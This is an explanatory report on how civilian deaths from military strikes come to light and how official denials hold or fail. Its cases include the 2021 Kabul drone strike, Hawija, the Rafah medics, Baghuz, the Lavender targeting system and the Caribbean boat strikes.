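On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 US troops and more than 170 other people. Three days later, US forces believed another attack was coming. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of a New York Times investigation, *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*, describes how a Reaper drone spent hours following a car driven by Zemari Ahmadi, then fired as he arrived home from work. The Pentagon announced that it had stopped an attack.

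Ahmadi's family contradicted this almost at once. His relative Aimal Ahmadi told the news agency AFP that the strike had killed ten civilians, including Aimal's young daughter, VOA reports. A photographer working for the Times was at the house the next day. The military stood by its account and called the attack a "righteous strike".

Times reporters interviewed people at the site and studied security camera footage. On 10 September they reported that Ahmadi, 43, worked for an American aid group. The military had mistaken water jugs for bombs, according to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Drone Killed 10 Afghans, Including Aid Worker & 7 Kids*. Gnych and Purkiss (2021) write that the Washington Post and CNN also investigated, and that on 17 September General McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted a "tragic" mistake.

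Few strikes happen in such favourable conditions for investigators. Kabul was a capital city with foreign journalists, cameras had recorded some of Ahmadi's movements, and his American employer could vouch for him. The United States had also announced the strike, so reporters only had to establish who had died. Gnych and Purkiss argued that the military should now review hundreds of other events in which it had probably killed civilians.

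The military's own evidence took much longer to obtain. The Pentagon released its video of the strike only after the Times sued, according to the ACLU, which represented Ahmadi's employer and relatives. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) describes 66 redacted pages from the military's inquiry that the Times obtained through a lawsuit and published 16 months after the strike.

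### Hawija: four years

Shortly after midnight on 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, setting off the explosives stored there. CENTCOM's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), the summary of an American inquiry, lists 136 destroyed and 544 damaged buildings.

Local people spoke to reporters within a day or so of the airstrike. One witness told Reuters that he had pulled the bodies of a family of six from the rubble. Iraq Body Count's *70 by airstrike and secondary explosions in Al-Awan, Hawija, west Kirkuk* records 70 deaths, 26 of them children, based on a Reuters report of 4 June and an early Airwars entry. But local people could not tell which country had sent the aircraft. Airwars notes that a provincial councillor blamed the French.

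The Coalition had announced that it bombed the factory, so outsiders knew almost immediately which alliance was responsible. The announcement did not name the country responsible. The Department of War explains that Coalition policy is to treat all civilian casualties as the combined result of "Coalition" action. Dutch ministers also refused to give details of their air strikes, on security grounds.

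The Dutch government learned of the harm within hours but took more than four years to admit it publicly. PAX's timeline shows that the pilots saw the second explosion and reported possible collateral damage. The defence ministry knew that same morning that civilians had probably died. On 15 June the minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, received an American assessment that up to 74 deaths were credible, but parliament heard nothing.

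The broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC publicly attributed the 2015 bombing in Iraq to the Netherlands on 18 October 2019. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch bomb killed 70 people in Iraq in 2015, Dutch media claims* (2019) says that unnamed sources had told them. Those sources were probably officials, in which case outsiders detected the deaths but learned from insiders which country was responsible. The ministry accepted responsibility 17 days later. It also admitted to the 2015 strike on Basim Razzo's family in Mosul.

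Under pressure from parliament, the ministry set up an independent commission in October 2020, led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager. It reported on 27 January 2025. According to PAX, its main findings were that parliament had received insufficient and incorrect information, and that the Netherlands had put off its responsibility for reporting civilian casualties for years. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports, for example, that Hennis had told members of parliament the pilot could have called off the attack if worried about the risks, but the commission found that the pilot had no say.

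Some of the delay may have come from poor record-keeping, though it is hard to tell from outside whether a file was lost or hidden. In a Tweede Kamer debate, a member of parliament listed disorder in the defence archives and obstruction of the search for the truth among the commission's conclusions. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* (2025) concerns video that an F-16 took the morning after the bombing. The ministry told parliament about the video in March 2025, two months after the commission (formally the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija) had reported, and the commission reopened its inquiry.

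### What speeds up an admission, and what slows it down

Detailed press reports about a single strike can bring a quick official admission. The Pentagon made one a week after the Times's account of the Kabul strike, and the Dutch ministry made one 17 days after NOS and NRC named it. Video helps because officials find it harder to defend a story that viewers can see is wrong. Press access helps because reporters can find witnesses while officials are still answering questions about the strike. Publicity does not always work this quickly, though, and the ministry took three years to admit the 2016 Mosul strike, which NOS and NRC had also helped expose.

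In Yemen, both sides caused delays. Amnesty International's *Yemen* (2025), an investigation of the strike on the Saada migrant detention centre, explains that a Houthi crackdown on activists and journalists had limited the organisation's ability to gather testimony and physical evidence. The Pentagon took up to ten months to assess the three deadly strikes, finishing by 1 February 2026, but the public learned the result only six months later, when US media published the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on 11 August.

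The extra time made little difference to the death toll at Ras Isa port. The Pentagon accepted 80 deaths, and Middle East Eye had reported in 2025 that Airwars counted at least 84. Nor did it remove basic errors. For Saada, the table in the Department of War's report has 68 dead and 47 injured, while the text below has the figures the other way round. (Only the table fits the report's total of 153 deaths.)

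Other causes of delay include the late release of satellite images, the reported decision to hold back the Minab findings until after an election, and concealment, as when the military hid the 2019 bombing in Syria until the Times reported it.

An office that must receive complaints probably matters most for strikes that never make the news. In 2025, US Africa Command acted on six reports of civilian harm, two of which came through its public reporting portal. It also reopened the case of the April 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child, after civil society groups sent it information. It examined the footage with new methods, conducted more interviews and accepted that a teenage boy had also died. That admission became public more than eight years after the strike, but it might never have been made without an office to receive the information. The Netherlands opened its own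 reporting portal in December 2024, according to Airwars.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions for preventing, investigating and responding to civilian harm. It led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, specialist staff in the regional commands and work on a shared database of incidents. ProPublica puts the total staff at around 200, about 30 of them at the centre. Standard records and permanent specialists could have prevented some of the failures documented in Khan's files.

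Soon after Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in 2025, he asked the top commanders how far to cut the programme. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine chose the mildest option, a 65 per cent cut in staff, and two asked to keep everything. He cut deeper, and in March 2025 staff learned that both the policy office and the centre would close, according to Ismay and Khan in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. Congress had to approve the centre's formal closure, as Stars and Stripes (2025) pointed out, so the centre still existed in name. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reports that the Army folded it into other offices that June.

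When the Iran war began, about two dozen people remained in the whole programme, some of them part-time. Central Command had one specialist left, though it had said it needed at least nine of its 16.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found in May that the department had fully achieved none of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline and might be failing to comply with its own policy. Federal law requires the department to have that policy and to give the public a way to submit allegations. The inspectors attributed only part of the failure to the cuts, because slow hiring and weak oversight had already delayed the plan. But the database, which was meant for work such as corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, had been on track for first use in October 2025 when the Army stopped paying for it. On the day the findings came out, the commander of the Iran war said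 the United States had no means of corroborating such reports, according to The Intercept (2026).

In July, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant might shorten the search for a matching strike, but any errors in the strike logs would carry over into its results.

Nobody has measured how much the cuts have delayed official admissions. Before any of these offices existed, the Pentagon admitted its Kabul mistake within 19 days, so famous cases may be admitted quickly without them. The 15 other Yemen incidents are probably a better test, because most have had far less attention. Central Command was still assessing them in February 2026, about nine months after the bombing ended.

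The programme may partly return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. In August, ProPublica still wrote that the revival could happen soon. In September, a multinational group that the United States had co-founded met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that Washington sent no delegation.

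## When does an official denial hold?

Governments deny harm in several ways, some of which are much easier for outsiders to disprove than others. Public evidence can leave an impartial reader with little reason to believe a denial, even if the government never withdraws it. Some denials hold because they are true, and Airwars itself has discounted some of the reports it collected.

| What the denial disputes | Evidence that can defeat it | When it tends to hold |
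|---|---|---|
| That the harm happened | Names, graves, images of damage | Remote places, deaths at sea |
| Who did it | Weapon type, flight records, the course of the attack | Both sides have the weapon, or several allies share the airspace |
| Who the victims were | Names, ages, jobs, testimony | The force says that adult men were secretly fighters |
| Whether it was lawful | Evidence of what the attackers could see | The answer depends on what commanders knew |
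| Whether the evidence is genuine | Early copies, other recordings, matches with the site | Only one recording exists and nobody can visit the place |

Whether a denial holds depends as much on its details as on its kind. A denial is hardest to disprove when it relies on information that only the military has. President Trump's claim that Iran had hit the Minab school was specific enough for video and satellite images to contradict it. But outsiders cannot test a military's statement that it "has no evidence" of civilian deaths, and many of the Pentagon's "non-credible" findings amounted to little more than that.

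### Fifteen emergency workers near Rafah

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers shot dead 15 emergency workers in Tel al-Sultan, near Rafah in southern Gaza. Eight worked for the Palestinian Red Crescent, six for Gaza's Civil Defence and one for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. An ambulance on its way to the site of an air strike had lost contact at 3:55 a.m., and the convoy that went to look for it came under fire soon after 5 a.m. Searchers found one body on 27 March and the other 14 on 30 March, in a mass grave near the crushed vehicles.

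The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) admitted the shooting but disputed who the victims were and whether the soldiers had done anything wrong. In *The Incident on March 23rd* (2025), the IDF said that the vehicles had approached "suspiciously", without coordination, headlights or emergency signals, and that the soldiers had killed a Hamas operative, Mohammad Amin Ibrahim Shubaki, and eight other militants.

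Munther Abed, a paramedic who survived the attack on the first ambulance, contradicted this on 2 April. In the BBC's *Survivor challenges Israeli account of attack on Gaza paramedics*, he said the ambulance's lights had been on, inside and out, until the shooting began. The BBC also noted that Shubaki was not on the list of the 15 dead. Abed's account did not persuade the military, which posted its own version on its website the same day.

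A video did persuade it. Refaat Radwan, one of the dead medics, recorded the video on his phone, and the New York Times published it on 4 April. It shows clearly marked vehicles with their emergency lights on and workers in reflective clothing as the gunfire starts. *Footage appears to contradict Israel's account*, an Associated Press report in The Boston Globe, explains how the agency checked its copy, which came from a UN diplomat. Abed confirmed the video was genuine, and two block-shaped concrete structures in it also appear in UN footage of the bodies being recovered.

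The military revised its account the next day. Nukta's *Israeli military changes initial account of Gaza aid worker killings*, a Reuters report, quotes an Israeli military official who said that whoever gave the first account had been "mistaken". According to the new account, soldiers had fired on a Hamas vehicle at about 4 a.m., killing two men and capturing a third. After a later warning from aerial surveillance about a suspicious group of vehicles, the soldiers expected another encounter with Hamas. The official said there had been fighters among the dead but would not explain how the military knew, because the information was classified. The IDF had withdrawn a claim that people could check against video but still made one that relied on secret files.

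The number of alleged militants fell from nine to six. International Business Times' *Israel Says Gaza Medics' Killing A 'Mistake,' To Dismiss Commander* reports that the head of the military's inquiry acknowledged that no weapons were found on the dead men. Their uniforms, known jobs and lack of weapons are strong evidence that they were working as rescuers. This evidence cannot rule out that some of them also belonged to Hamas, so that part of the denial has not been disproved. Even if they did, the laws of war generally protect medics while they are doing medical work.

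The story of the Hamas vehicle has held up less well. The two dead men and the prisoner in it match the crew of the first ambulance. Two medics died in that ambulance, and soldiers took Abed from it and later released him. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (August 2026) stated that the vehicles hit in the first two shootings had turned out to be a fire truck and ambulances. The military appears to have quietly accepted that there was no separate Hamas vehicle.

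### The inquiry and the sound of the shots

The military finished its inquiry within a month. The IDF's *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles* (2025) blamed an "operational misunderstanding". It said poor night visibility had kept the deputy battalion commander from recognising the ambulances at first. The inquiry found that the soldiers had broken orders when they fired on a UN vehicle about 15 minutes later, and that crushing the vehicles had been wrong, but it found no attempt to hide the killings and no evidence of executions.

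Two later accounts challenged the summary, one from inside the military and one from outside. On 23 April, the newspaper Haaretz reported that the summary left out important findings: the unit had known to expect more ambulances, the military's own rules allowed rescuers to use the road, and a reconstruction with the commander had shown that the flashing lights would have been clearly visible. Outsiders could have worked out what the soldiers could see from their position, but they could hardly have known that the unit had been told to expect more ambulances.

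Ten months later, Earshot and Forensic Architecture published the outside account, *Israeli Executions of Palestinian Aid Workers and Efforts to Conceal Evidence* (2026). Earshot investigates events through sound recordings. The two groups interviewed both surviving Red Crescent workers and built a 3D model of the site, then used the echoes of the gunfire to work out where the shooters had stood. They counted at least 910 shots in three recordings, 844 of them within five and a half minutes. At least eight shots came from among the emergency vehicles, including one fired one to four metres from the paramedic Ashraf Abu Libda, whose voice is not heard again.

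The military official said in April 2025 that soldiers opened fire from a distance, and denied that they shot medics at close range. The first claim may be true, since Earshot and Forensic Architecture also concluded that the soldiers advanced as they fired. The echoes are good evidence against the denial. Neither the echoes nor the autopsies show what the soldiers believed about the people in front of them. According to DW, the president of the Red Crescent told reporters that the medics had been shot in the upper body "with the intent to kill", but the position of a wound is weak evidence of intent in a burst of hundreds of shots.

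The video exposed a false report to the public, and may also have exposed it to senior officers, who are the principals in principal-agent terms. The first report from the field had not mentioned lights, and the military dismissed the deputy commander partly because the account he gave in his debriefing was incomplete and inaccurate.

### Calling the evidence fake

In Rafah, the military changed its story instead of calling the video a fake. Other governments have tried to discredit the evidence. In 2019, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty party gains from the existence of fakes, which lets it dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

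In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether false denials work. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults, using real scandals involving four former politicians, two from each main party. Of the participants, 11,820 read about a scandal and 3,467 watched it on video. Some then read a reply in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version said that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers based the first version partly on Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, who had dismissed an Amnesty International report with the words "You can forge anything these days".

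Both replies worked against written stories, raising support for the politician by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. These effects are modest, but substantial for a single statement. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent.

The same replies mostly failed against video. Of four comparisons, only one showed a clear gain, in a November 2022 test where the politician blamed opponents. The lies also raised support more reliably than they reduced belief in the scandal, so some participants may have cared more about having a reason to stay loyal than about knowing what had happened.

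A smaller experiment did find that a politician could benefit from falsely calling a real video fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more likely to think someone had manipulated the clip.

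The studies' different comparisons could explain much of their disagreement. Schiff and colleagues compared a lie about a video with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which admits the fault and may lower a politician's rating on its own. Belief that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the lie's advantage (0.20 of 1.22 points). Most of the German participants were also students. The experiment suggests that it has become easier to cast doubt on genuine video, but it does not show that viewers now generally reject it.

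These findings transfer only loosely to war. The participants judged one politician's embarrassing behaviour a few minutes after hearing a reply, without seeing an independent check of the evidence. An air strike may produce dozens of recordings, along with bodies, damage and witnesses, so officials who claim fakery have much more to explain away. But viewers may also be more willing to believe a wartime denial, because the footage often comes from strangers in a country they know little about, and loyalty to an army at war may be stronger than loyalty to a party.

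The difference between text and video probably matters most for survivors. If people dismiss written accounts more readily than pictures, denials will work best against harm that nobody filmed. Rafah fits this pattern, since Abed's account and Radwan's video agreed about the lights, but the military changed its account only after the video appeared. But this is one case, and the military may have changed its account because it now had two sources to answer.

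### Fake and genuine footage in recent wars

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the BBC's verification team found AI-made videos of missile damage and downed aircraft. The three most popular had more than 100 million views in total. Such clips can mislead people about a war for a few days, but geolocation usually exposes them because the streets they show don't match any real place.

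A fake recording of a real strike is harder to deal with. On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran and killed dozens of people. A short clip that seemed to show the explosion at the prison gate spread almost immediately. The Israeli foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared it, and several news organisations used it before analysts concluded that it was probably AI-made. Satellite images and photographs from the ground confirmed the attack. If the clip had been the only evidence, exposing it as fake could have persuaded people that the prison had never been hit.

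Governments have also dismissed genuine footage. After its first strike on a boat in the Caribbean, in September 2025, the US government released a video of the explosion. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said it appeared to be AI-made, citing an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot. Reuters checked the clip and found no sign of manipulation. Ñáñez was a critic of the strike, but if people had believed him, his claim would have helped to hide the deaths of the men on board.

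Doubt can also spread without an official denial, as it did when AI chatbots misattributed the photograph of the Minab graves. None of these episodes stopped investigators from establishing the main facts, but they used up time in the first days, when people are most likely to believe a denial.

### How investigators protect their evidence

Investigators can answer a claim that footage is fake by preserving the earliest copy they can find and recording its hash. A hash can show whether the file has changed since it was saved, but it cannot prove that the file was genuine at that point. Investigators therefore also need recordings by other people and a match with the physical site, and they need to publish their reasoning so that a sceptic can repeat each step.

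The Berkeley Protocol sets out general principles, and the method that Bellingcat and GLAN wrote for Ukraine turns them into routine steps. Investigators work on an encrypted work device with a separate user account. They may not edit the automatic log of the pages they visit or contact a source without permission. They must also look for material that could help a future defendant, such as signs of soldiers at the site. If they kept only incriminating clips, a defence lawyer could fairly argue that they had missed an innocent explanation. They must leave it to lawyers to judge whether an attack was legal.

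This takes time and money, and Bellingcat and GLAN accept that it may not suit an organisation that needs to process a lot of data quickly. Airwars, for example, could hardly have followed it for more than 14,000 incidents.

The two organisations launched their Justice and Accountability Unit in 2022 to apply the method. According to GLAN's *Justice and Accountability Unit*, they kept it separate from Bellingcat's journalism to prevent bias. The unit stopped operating in July 2025, and GLAN continues the legal work through a project called DRAGNET. War crimes trials often begin many years after the crime. The logs should still show what the investigators did, but a court may want to question the investigators themselves, which is harder now that the unit has closed.

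### A mock trial and a real warrant

In February 2021, GLAN, Bellingcat and Swansea University tested an early version of the method in a mock hearing under English law. *Putting Principles into Practice*, by Minogue, Allen and colleagues, describes the case. The defendant was a fictional Saudi pilot, but the evidence was a real video of an air strike on the presidential office in Sana'a, Yemen, on 7 May 2018. Joanna Korner, now a judge at the International Criminal Court, had to decide whether a jury could see the video.

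The pilot's story included most of the denials in the table above. He first denied being involved. When police showed him the details, he admitted the mission but claimed he had bombed Houthi leaders at 7 a.m., when no civilians were present, and that the video was propaganda. The light and shadows in the video pointed to a later time. The video also showed civilians in the street between the first bomb and the second, under a sky clear enough for a pilot to have seen them.

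The defence had good grounds to challenge the video because nobody knew who had filmed it, somebody had joined two clips together, and the man who posted it was hostile to the Saudi-led coalition. Korner still admitted it because other evidence supported it: an expert's analysis, other posts about the attack, a doctor who had treated the wounded, the visible damage, and the pilot's own admission that he had flown that day. She excluded the voices on the recording because she thought they would prejudice a jury more than inform it.

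One of her reasons has become much weaker since 2021. The video had appeared online within hours of the attack, which she thought was too soon for anyone to have made such a sophisticated fake. AI tools can now produce a convincing clip in minutes, so a judge today would have to rely more on the other evidence. The exercise also barely tested whether the file could have changed between its discovery and the hearing, a question that Minogue and colleagues say would matter a great deal in a real trial.

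Real courts have relied on similar material. In August 2017, the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on videos that appeared to show him carrying out or ordering executions. The judges who issued a second warrant in 2018 noted an expert report that had found no trace of forgery. But a warrant requires much less proof than a conviction, and no defence lawyer ever challenged the videos at trial because gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021.

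In 2010, in a case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, the ICC required anyone submitting a video to show that it was original and unaltered, and to provide evidence of when or where it was filmed. In more recent cases, ICC judges have tended to accept material first and decide at the end how much it proves. That makes it easier to submit an anonymous video, but the judges may still give it very little weight.

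### Being believed and getting results

The Rafah video changed the official account within a day. Within a month, the military had dismissed the deputy commander and reprimanded the brigade commander. Military prosecutors took almost 17 months, until 19 August 2026, to find a reasonable suspicion of a crime and open a criminal investigation.

The Israeli military opened an investigation into the deaths of five-year-old Hind Rajab, six of her relatives and two ambulance workers in Gaza City in January 2024. It had first said that its troops were not within firing range of the family's car, but Ayyub and al-Mughrabi (2026) report that it has since acknowledged firing on the car. The stated reason for the investigation is narrower than that admission and covers only alleged failures in coordinating the ambulance's journey. Rights groups told Reuters that such investigations rarely end in convictions.

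*Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026) describes the probes as the military's first criminal investigations into its troops' conduct in the Gaza war. The military had by then reviewed about 150 incidents and announced decisions on five. Its announcement did not mention the August 2025 strikes on a hospital that killed five journalists, one of whom had worked for the AP.

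Prosecutors closed the other three cases. One was the killing of seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024. The military admitted striking their vehicles by mistake, and soon removed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three others. The prosecutors later found "serious failures" but no reasonable suspicion of a crime, because the officers had believed that Hamas fighters were in the vehicles. By then nobody disputed the event, the attacker or the victims, so more video of the strike would probably have made no difference.

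The other two cases concerned staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). In one, the military said that soldiers had fired a shell at a building without the latest information that MSF was using it, and that they could not see the sign on the front because they were behind the building. Outsiders can check where the sign was, but not what information the soldiers had. MSF responded that there was no prospect of accountability for its staff's deaths within the Israeli legal system.

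Hind Rajab's grandmother has asked for an international investigation instead. Foreign investigators would not answer to the Israeli military, which would make their conclusions easier to trust. But the investigators could not prove what the soldiers knew when they fired without radio recordings, orders and testimony that the military controls.

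## What has come out only through insiders?

As with the Rafah shootings, outsiders and insiders usually answer different questions about an attack.

| Question | What outsiders can establish | What insiders can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Did harm occur? | Often, if there are survivors, bodies or images | Only if somebody in the force saw or recorded it |
| Who caused it? | Often, unless both sides own the weapon or allies share the airspace | Usually, from strike logs |
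| What did the force know? | What anyone in its position could have seen | What its members did see, and which warnings they received |
| Who gave the order? | Seldom | Usually, though witnesses may contradict each other |
| Under what rule? | Only if the force publishes the rule | The rule, and how people applied it in practice |
| Was it concealed? | That an official statement is false | Who knew, and what they did about it |

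### Baghuz: the crowd by the river

In March 2019 Islamic State was defending its last territory, a camp at Baghuz in eastern Syria that held thousands of fighters and relatives. Local people quickly reported mass deaths there. According to Airwars, the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights said Coalition bombing had killed 160 civilians, including 45 children, and that people had buried the bodies on the morning of 20 March. A Syrian activist group published photographs of burned corpses the same day. Other local sources reported up to 300 deaths.

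Outsiders knew the place, the approximate date and the likely culprit. They could not distinguish one strike from the rest of the bombardment, and local sources said that Kurdish intelligence officers were keeping journalists out of the camp. According to The Intercept (2021), a CBS reporter near Baghuz watched air strikes that month and found it hard to imagine anyone surviving. On 31 May the Coalition rejected Airwars's report because it lacked detail about the time and place.

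People inside the force knew much more from the first minutes. Staff at an air base in Qatar were watching live drone video on 18 March when an American F-15 bombed a crowd. Somebody asked in a secure chat who had dropped the bomb, and an analyst answered, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*, which annotates the military's later account, describes how an Air Force lawyer ordered the aircrews to preserve their video and told his superiors that the strike might be a war crime.

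*U.S. Covered Up Airstrike in Syria That Killed Scores of Civilians*, a summary of the New York Times investigation in the partisan magazine The New American, names the lawyer as Dean Korsak. Korsak got no satisfactory answer from military investigators and complained to the Pentagon inspector general's hotline in August 2019. Gene Tate, an evaluator in the inspector general's office, then reviewed the available video and saw women and children huddled away from the fighting and about two people with weapons. He could not find the drone footage that the special operations task force had relied on when it called in the strike.

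The insiders also revealed what had happened to the inquiry. In May 2019, the same month the Coalition publicly rejected Airwars's report, the task force concluded that the strike had killed four civilians. It sent its findings to the headquarters in Baghdad and Florida that October, but the Baghdad headquarters never reviewed or closed the case, and the Florida headquarters never sent a reminder. As a result, the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress omitted the deaths. Central Command first acknowledged the strike in November 2021, after the Times sent the command its findings.

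The Army and its critics agree that the reporting failed, but they disagree about why. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022) describes a review of 124 documents and 29 hours of video led by General Michael Garrett. He found that the commander had not broken the law of war, that the hotline complaint was unsubstantiated, and that nobody had acted with intent to conceal. He blamed missed deadlines and unfinished paperwork. Tate disagreed. According to Common Dreams, he told reporters that the staff involved did not think the reporting was late, saying, "We believe there was no reporting." Human Rights Watch (2022) objected that the Pentagon had released only a summary. Readers can confirm the reporting failure from that summary, but they cannot test Garrett's conclusion about intent without the full report.

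The death toll is also unsettled. In 2021 Central Command counted 80 dead: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 people it could not classify. Officials familiar with Garrett's classified report said its count was 56 dead, 52 of them militants. The number of civilians stayed at four while the number of people classed as militants rose from 16 to 52, and the public has not seen the reasoning. The Observatory's figure of 160 civilians may include deaths from other strikes.

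Eight days before the F-15 attack, local media reported that Coalition strikes on the same camp had killed 50 to 70 civilians, and a Coalition spokesman said he saw no evidence of it (Airwars). No comparable insider account of those earlier strikes appears to have become public, so outsiders have had little chance of finding out whether they were just as deadly or the reports were wrong.

### Lavender: 20 seconds per target

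The Baghuz insiders explained one strike, while six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024 described a procedure behind thousands. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) reports that an AI system of that name scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The system learned from data on known members and compared other people's features, such as communication patterns, with theirs. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

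Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and concluded that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers treat the output much like an order. For junior suspects, they had only to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing beyond his approval. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

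The error rate is less certain than it sounds. For a random sample of 400, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. The definition of a member is a bigger problem, since one source said the training data had included civil defence workers. B. also said that on days with too few targets, officers lowered the score needed to mark a person, which would tend to raise the share of mistakes. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, but nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the air force bombed.

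Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. The sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

The IDF replied to The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it used no AI system to identify or predict who was a terrorist. It said that analysts must examine each target independently, that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike, and that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Part of this is compatible with the officers' account, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024)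 also notes that the military did not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the two sides contradict each other about whether software predicted who was a militant.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the military's systems. The officers' account is still fairly strong evidence, partly because some of them approved of the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, so he was hardly trying to discredit Lavender when he said how little he had checked. The figure of 20 seconds, however, comes from him alone and may not be typical.

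Investigators could not have learned any of this from the rubble. They can establish that a bomb destroyed a house at night, name the family inside and perhaps find out that the father was a policeman. But the ruins would look the same if an analyst had studied him for a month, if B. had approved him as a target in 20 seconds, or if he had borrowed a militant's old phone. Hundreds of similar ruins might suggest a policy of bombing people at home, but they would not show whether software or people had chosen the targets, or how many civilian deaths the rules allowed.

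### The second strike on the boat

On 2 September 2025 President Trump posted a video of an American strike on a boat in the Caribbean and said it had killed 11 terrorists. The video showed one explosion. Eight days later, two American officials disclosed in The Intercept's *U.S. Attacked Boat Near Venezuela Multiple Times to Kill Survivors* (2025) that people had survived the explosion and that US forces had then killed them.

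The story had little visible effect until late November, when the Washington Post reported more detail from two people with direct knowledge of the operation. The Republican and Democratic leaders of both armed services committees said they would look into it, according to Good Morning America. On 1 December the White House confirmed the second strike and said Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, had ordered it (Bloomberg Government, *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike*, 2025). The next day an official told PBS there had been four strikes.

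Members of Congress saw the full video on 4 December. The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025) reports that two men had climbed onto a piece of the capsized hull and stayed there for about 45 minutes before the second missile. No other vessels were nearby. The laws of war forbid attacks on shipwrecked people, and the delay makes it hard to describe the decision to strike again as a reflex.

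The official explanation for the second attack changed. ABC57 reports that Pentagon officials first told lawmakers the aim was to remove a danger to navigation. In December, Bradley told lawmakers that cocaine might remain in the wreck and that the men could have drifted to another boat and rejoined "the fight". *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Bradley asked his command's top lawyer whether a second attack would be legal. According to a lawmaker, Bradley said the lawyer had called it lawful, but the lawyer's actual words are not public.

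The Intercept (2026) reported in June that a senior officer had told a closed briefing that some of the dead may have been victims of human trafficking. That would explain why a supposed drug boat carried 11 people, and it would mean the force did not know whom it was killing.

The disclosures forced an admission and a congressional inquiry but did not end the campaign. *Went to Sea and Never Came Back* (Democracy Now!, 2026) reports that by September 2026 US forces had killed at least 227 people in nearly 70 strikes, and the government had still not released the video of the second strike. *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the military notified the Coast Guard after two strikes that June left survivors. The Coast Guard ended one of the searches after a day without finding anyone.

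### What insiders did not report

In many other cases, nobody inside reports the harm. In November 2005, US Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians in Haditha, and a Marine statement blamed a roadside bomb for civilian deaths. The Marines who had done the shooting knew this was false, but the public learned of the killings in March 2006, when Time magazine published an investigation prompted by an Iraqi student's video of the aftermath. Senator Warren's office (2024) released a letter accusing the Pentagon of repeatedly misleading the public about the killings.

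In other cases, insiders had nothing to reveal because they did not know what they had done. The crew and commanders in the 2021 Kabul strike thought they had stopped a bomber, and those at Tokhar thought they had killed 85 fighters. During the 2019 raid on Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, American air strikes killed Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and his cousin. Michigan Public reports that NPR investigated with relatives' help and found flaws in the official account. Central Command said it had not ordered a formal investigation because it did not consider the allegations credible. A conscientious officer who trusted that assessment would have had no reason to contact a reporter.

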